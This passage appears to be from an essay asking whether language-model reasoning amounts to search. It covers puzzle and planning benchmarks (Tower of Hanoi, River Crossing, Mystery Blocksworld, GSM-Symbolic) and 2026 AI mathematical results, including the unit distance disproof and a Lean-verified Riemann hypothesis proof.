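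Shojaee and colleagues ran their own test of the difference by putting an algorithm in the prompt, so that the model would only have to follow it. Performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the model's difficulty was in carrying out the steps. They then repeated the test with Checker Jumping to show that the result did not depend on one famous puzzle. But the algorithm they supplied for it was a blind search, which tries sliding or jumping each checker in turn and backtracks when that fails. A model that followed it would still have had to find the solution, so the failures on the two puzzles may have had different causes.

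River Crossing is a better test of search, and the models' failures on it are harder to excuse. With three pairs, the six people and the boat can each be on either bank, which gives only 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, many of them illegal. A person could work through them on paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule by the fourth crossing, although it could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few examples because river crossings with more than two pairs are rare on the web.

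In one published chain for the puzzle with two pairs, Claude sends both actors across, leaves both agents behind, and then wrongly flags this legal position as a problem. A search that rejects good positions can fail on a tiny puzzle, just as GPT-4's pruning sometimes discarded correct crossword grids. This looks like a search with a bad checker, though the same mistake would also hurt a solver following a single line.

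A more informative experiment would compare puzzles of the same length. In one version, a rule in the prompt would determine every move. In the other, the solver would have to choose between moves that only later turn out to be good or bad. Failure on both would show that the model had trouble keeping track of its steps, while failure on only the second would show that it had trouble with search. Apple's puzzles differ in length, familiarity and number of choices all at once, so comparing them can't separate these causes.

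### Changing the words and keeping the problem

Since 2022, Kambhampati's group has tested language models on Blocks World planning problems and, to control for familiarity, on a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. The disguised version replaces the names of actions and relations with unrelated words, so that picking up a block might become "attack". A conventional planning program does equally well on both, because it uses only the structure of the problem.

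No ordinary language model that the group tested solved even 5% of the disguised problems, though the best solved well over half of the plain ones. In 2024, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati found that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Late in 2025, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues reported that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a well-established planning program. Disguising the names still lowered the scores of all the language models they tested, though by less than in earlier studies.

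The gap between the two versions shows that the models rely partly on what the words mean. People do too, so the gap doesn't show that the models don't reason. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people have to decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most get it wrong. When the rule is instead that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, most people get it right, although the logic is the same.

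Irrelevant details cause a similar problem. In the 2024 study GSM-Symbolic, Iman Mirzadeh and others who later worked on *The Illusion of Thinking* added remarks that didn't affect the answer to school word problems. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. They were probably following the pattern of similar problems, in which a number in the question usually matters.

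Asking a question in several slightly different forms also helps to show what kind of mistakes a model makes. Suppose a model averages 97% on single questions. If its errors are random slips, it will get all ten versions of a question right only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). If it always gets the same 3% of questions wrong, it will get all ten versions right 97% of the time. A large gap between accuracy on single tries and accuracy on all ten versions therefore points to slips, while a small gap points to particular things the model can't do. Most published scores are only averages, so they can't be used to distinguish the two.

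The models in Apple's study are also much weaker than those of late 2026. The mathematics that models have done since the study makes it hard to believe that they have any general limit at the level of a three-pair river crossing.

### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Paul Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, which grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The improvement is small for any ordinary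 number of points, but it grows with n, contrary to Erdős's conjecture.

The proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, which OpenAI had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor connected to a program that searches through proof strategies. The company was trying it on a collection of Erdős's problems. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the presentation using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Human mathematicians checked the result. Lean versions followed. One of them, which *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes, has 14,831 lines and assumes two older theorems without proving them.

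OpenAI's summary of the chain of thought is 120 pages long. In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, Rybin (2026) assumed that the full chain was 20 times longer, or at most one or two million tokens, and estimated that it cost less than $100. The factor of 20 is a guess. Rybin also puts a modern model's context limit at about 400,000 tokens, so either the factor is too high, or the internal model could handle much more text, or the work was not one ordinary chain. Even generating two million tokens would take a tiny fraction of the computation needed for a blind search through possible proofs.

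The chain looks like a search. Arul Shankar, one of the mathematicians who wrote the remarks, reports that the model went quickly through a great many ideas from different parts of mathematics, and spent most of its effort trying to disprove the conjecture. In one passage, it wrote that good arrangements might need very complicated algebraic numbers, and added, "Number fields deserve a closer look." (A number field is an extension of the ordinary fractions, such as the one that includes the square root of −1.) When it reached the crucial idea, in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically", it stopped switching between ideas and worked methodically towards the proof.

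The model apparently considered two types of tower for building its number fields and picked the less convenient one, for a reason that was not very good. A line in its chain of thought mentions possible "nuisances" with the type it rejected, which Alon and colleagues found slightly simpler to work with.

Finding the idea took more than trying the obvious next step. Erdős's grid uses the Gaussian integers, a simple system of numbers such as 3 + 2i. The natural way to generalise it is to choose a different number system and take larger and larger grids within it. Sawin worked out that this gives exactly Erdős's bound, whichever system one chooses. The improvement appears only with a sequence of ever more complicated systems, while the limit on the size of the points stays fixed. A greedy search guided by the best bound so far would probably have given up before this, because trying several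 systems one at a time would have shown no improvement.

Jacob Tsimerman, another of the mathematicians, had once tried to build a counterexample from number fields himself. He considered using more and more complicated fields but found this "very scary", since such attempts take a long time and often fail. He suggests that models may have an advantage because they can keep working on difficult approaches without feeling overwhelmed.

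All of this relies on the model's chain of thought, which can inaccurately reflect the computation behind it. OpenAI could test the search directly by restarting the model many times from each of several points in the chain and counting how often it still found a proof. If it nearly always succeeded from the paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically", but only once in a thousand runs from the page before, then the idea in that paragraph was the decisive step, and reaching it took luck or many attempts. If it usually succeeded from much earlier, it was already following a direction that reliably led to the proof.

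### Wide search or insight

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who also contributed to the remarks, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things until it got lucky. He added that he wasn't saying this had happened.

He also outlined a way to make the question more precise. Imagine giving an expert the shortest sequence of hints, k bits long, that would let them reconstruct a proof in time t. Without the hints, the expert could try all the possible sequences, so Gowers suggests measuring the proof's difficulty by something like

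2ᵏ + t.

For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. That hint is a single bit of information, but a very surprising one, because nearly everybody believed the conjecture. A later hint would be to try number fields of increasing degree. Gowers suspects that the full sequence of hints is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's famous proof about a related problem would need a much longer one.

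The formula shows where wide search stops working. A machine can try all 1,024 possibilities for a ten-bit sequence, but a 40-bit sequence has about a trillion. A system that relied on trying everything should therefore do well on problems that need a few hints, however obscure, and fail on those that need many. Gowers saw no obvious sign in the chain that the model explored possible hints less efficiently than people do, although he noted that each written step might have taken a lot of thinking.

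By August, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten more major problems, and a model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that the most famous successes were still nearly all counterexamples. The Jacobian conjecture says roughly that if a map given by polynomials changes volume by the same factor everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample with routine algebra, but the mathematician Terence Tao noted that brute force would be highly unlikely to find this one. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² combinations, so the model must have been very selective about which ones it tried.

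Gowers also warned that "counterexample" is harder to define than it looks. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number above some point N is the sum of three primes. One could call this a counterexample to the claim that, for every N, some larger odd number is not such a sum. Nobody describes it that way, because Vinogradov's work went into showing that all large odd numbers have the property, and finding N was an afterthought. So the form of a theorem doesn't show whether somebody found it by searching for an object.

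AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches explicitly, had much more modest results in 2025. It has a language model propose programs, scores what they produce and builds on the best. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians who tried it on 67 problems report that it slightly improved the best known solution on 23 and matched it on 36. This shows that a wide search with a reliable score doesn't guarantee a major discovery. It doesn't show that one long chain is better than organised search, because the problems and the underlying models were different.

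There is also some evidence that longer thinking achieves more than extra attempts. Rybin compared OpenAI's figures for increasingly long chains of thought with what separate attempts would achieve using the same amount of computation, and found that the longer chains did better. If the model were only making independent guesses, we would expect a chain twice as long to do about as well as two separate attempts. The result suggests that later parts of the chain build on earlier ones.

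### Counting the failures

Lists of solved problems don't show how often models fail. Daniel Litt, another contributor to the remarks, points out that the best autonomous results have come from running models through whole lists of problems and keeping the ones they solve, whereas a mathematician chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves about 0.4% of minor open problems on one attempt, and thinks it mostly solves the same few problems each time rather than having a small chance on each. At that rate, it would solve about four problems on a list of 1,000, and the public would hear only about those.

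Melanie Matchett Wood adds in the same remarks that the published proof does not show how often models' claimed proofs have been wrong. She believes that experts with the right mix of knowledge would have found the unit distance counterexample if they had looked for it together, but nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. On her account, the model succeeded partly because people had not given the problem the same attention.

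In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, puts the number at 706. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta's figure of 377, most of which came from a single prompt. Gowers had argued in August that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, there would be more of a flood of results, and the October release was at least the beginning of one. For the question of whether reasoning is search, the number of runs matters more than the number of prompts, and one prompt may start many runs. Rybin thinks that products such as GPT-5.5 Pro probably start between 5 and 100 copies of a model and combine their results, although the companies that make them have not published the details.

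The same suspicion about selection does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Under the hypothesis, all these points lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions, and this determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on why it matters that people had named this problem in advance. Before the proof, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

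In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt by an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. The attempt did raise the share of these zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found together, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted every step.

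This proof counts against the idea that models can only find counterexamples. It came about very differently from the unit distance result. Torres, citing Quanta, reports that Alpöge guided Claude over months of repeated work. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in a statement quoted in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026). The proof was therefore the work of a mathematician and a model, with a proof checker available to both, and it doesn't show what Claude would have done alone.

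The proof is so long that producing it must have involved a great deal of checking, discarding and rewriting, which is search with a verifier. If each line had only a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, and nobody checked or repaired anything, all 17 million lines would be right about once in 24 million attempts. The finished code doesn't show how much of the search happened in Claude's chains of thought and how much in the exchange between Claude, Lean and Alpöge. The logs of those months would show which ideas came from whom, and how many approaches Claude dropped before Lean's output or Alpöge prompted it to.
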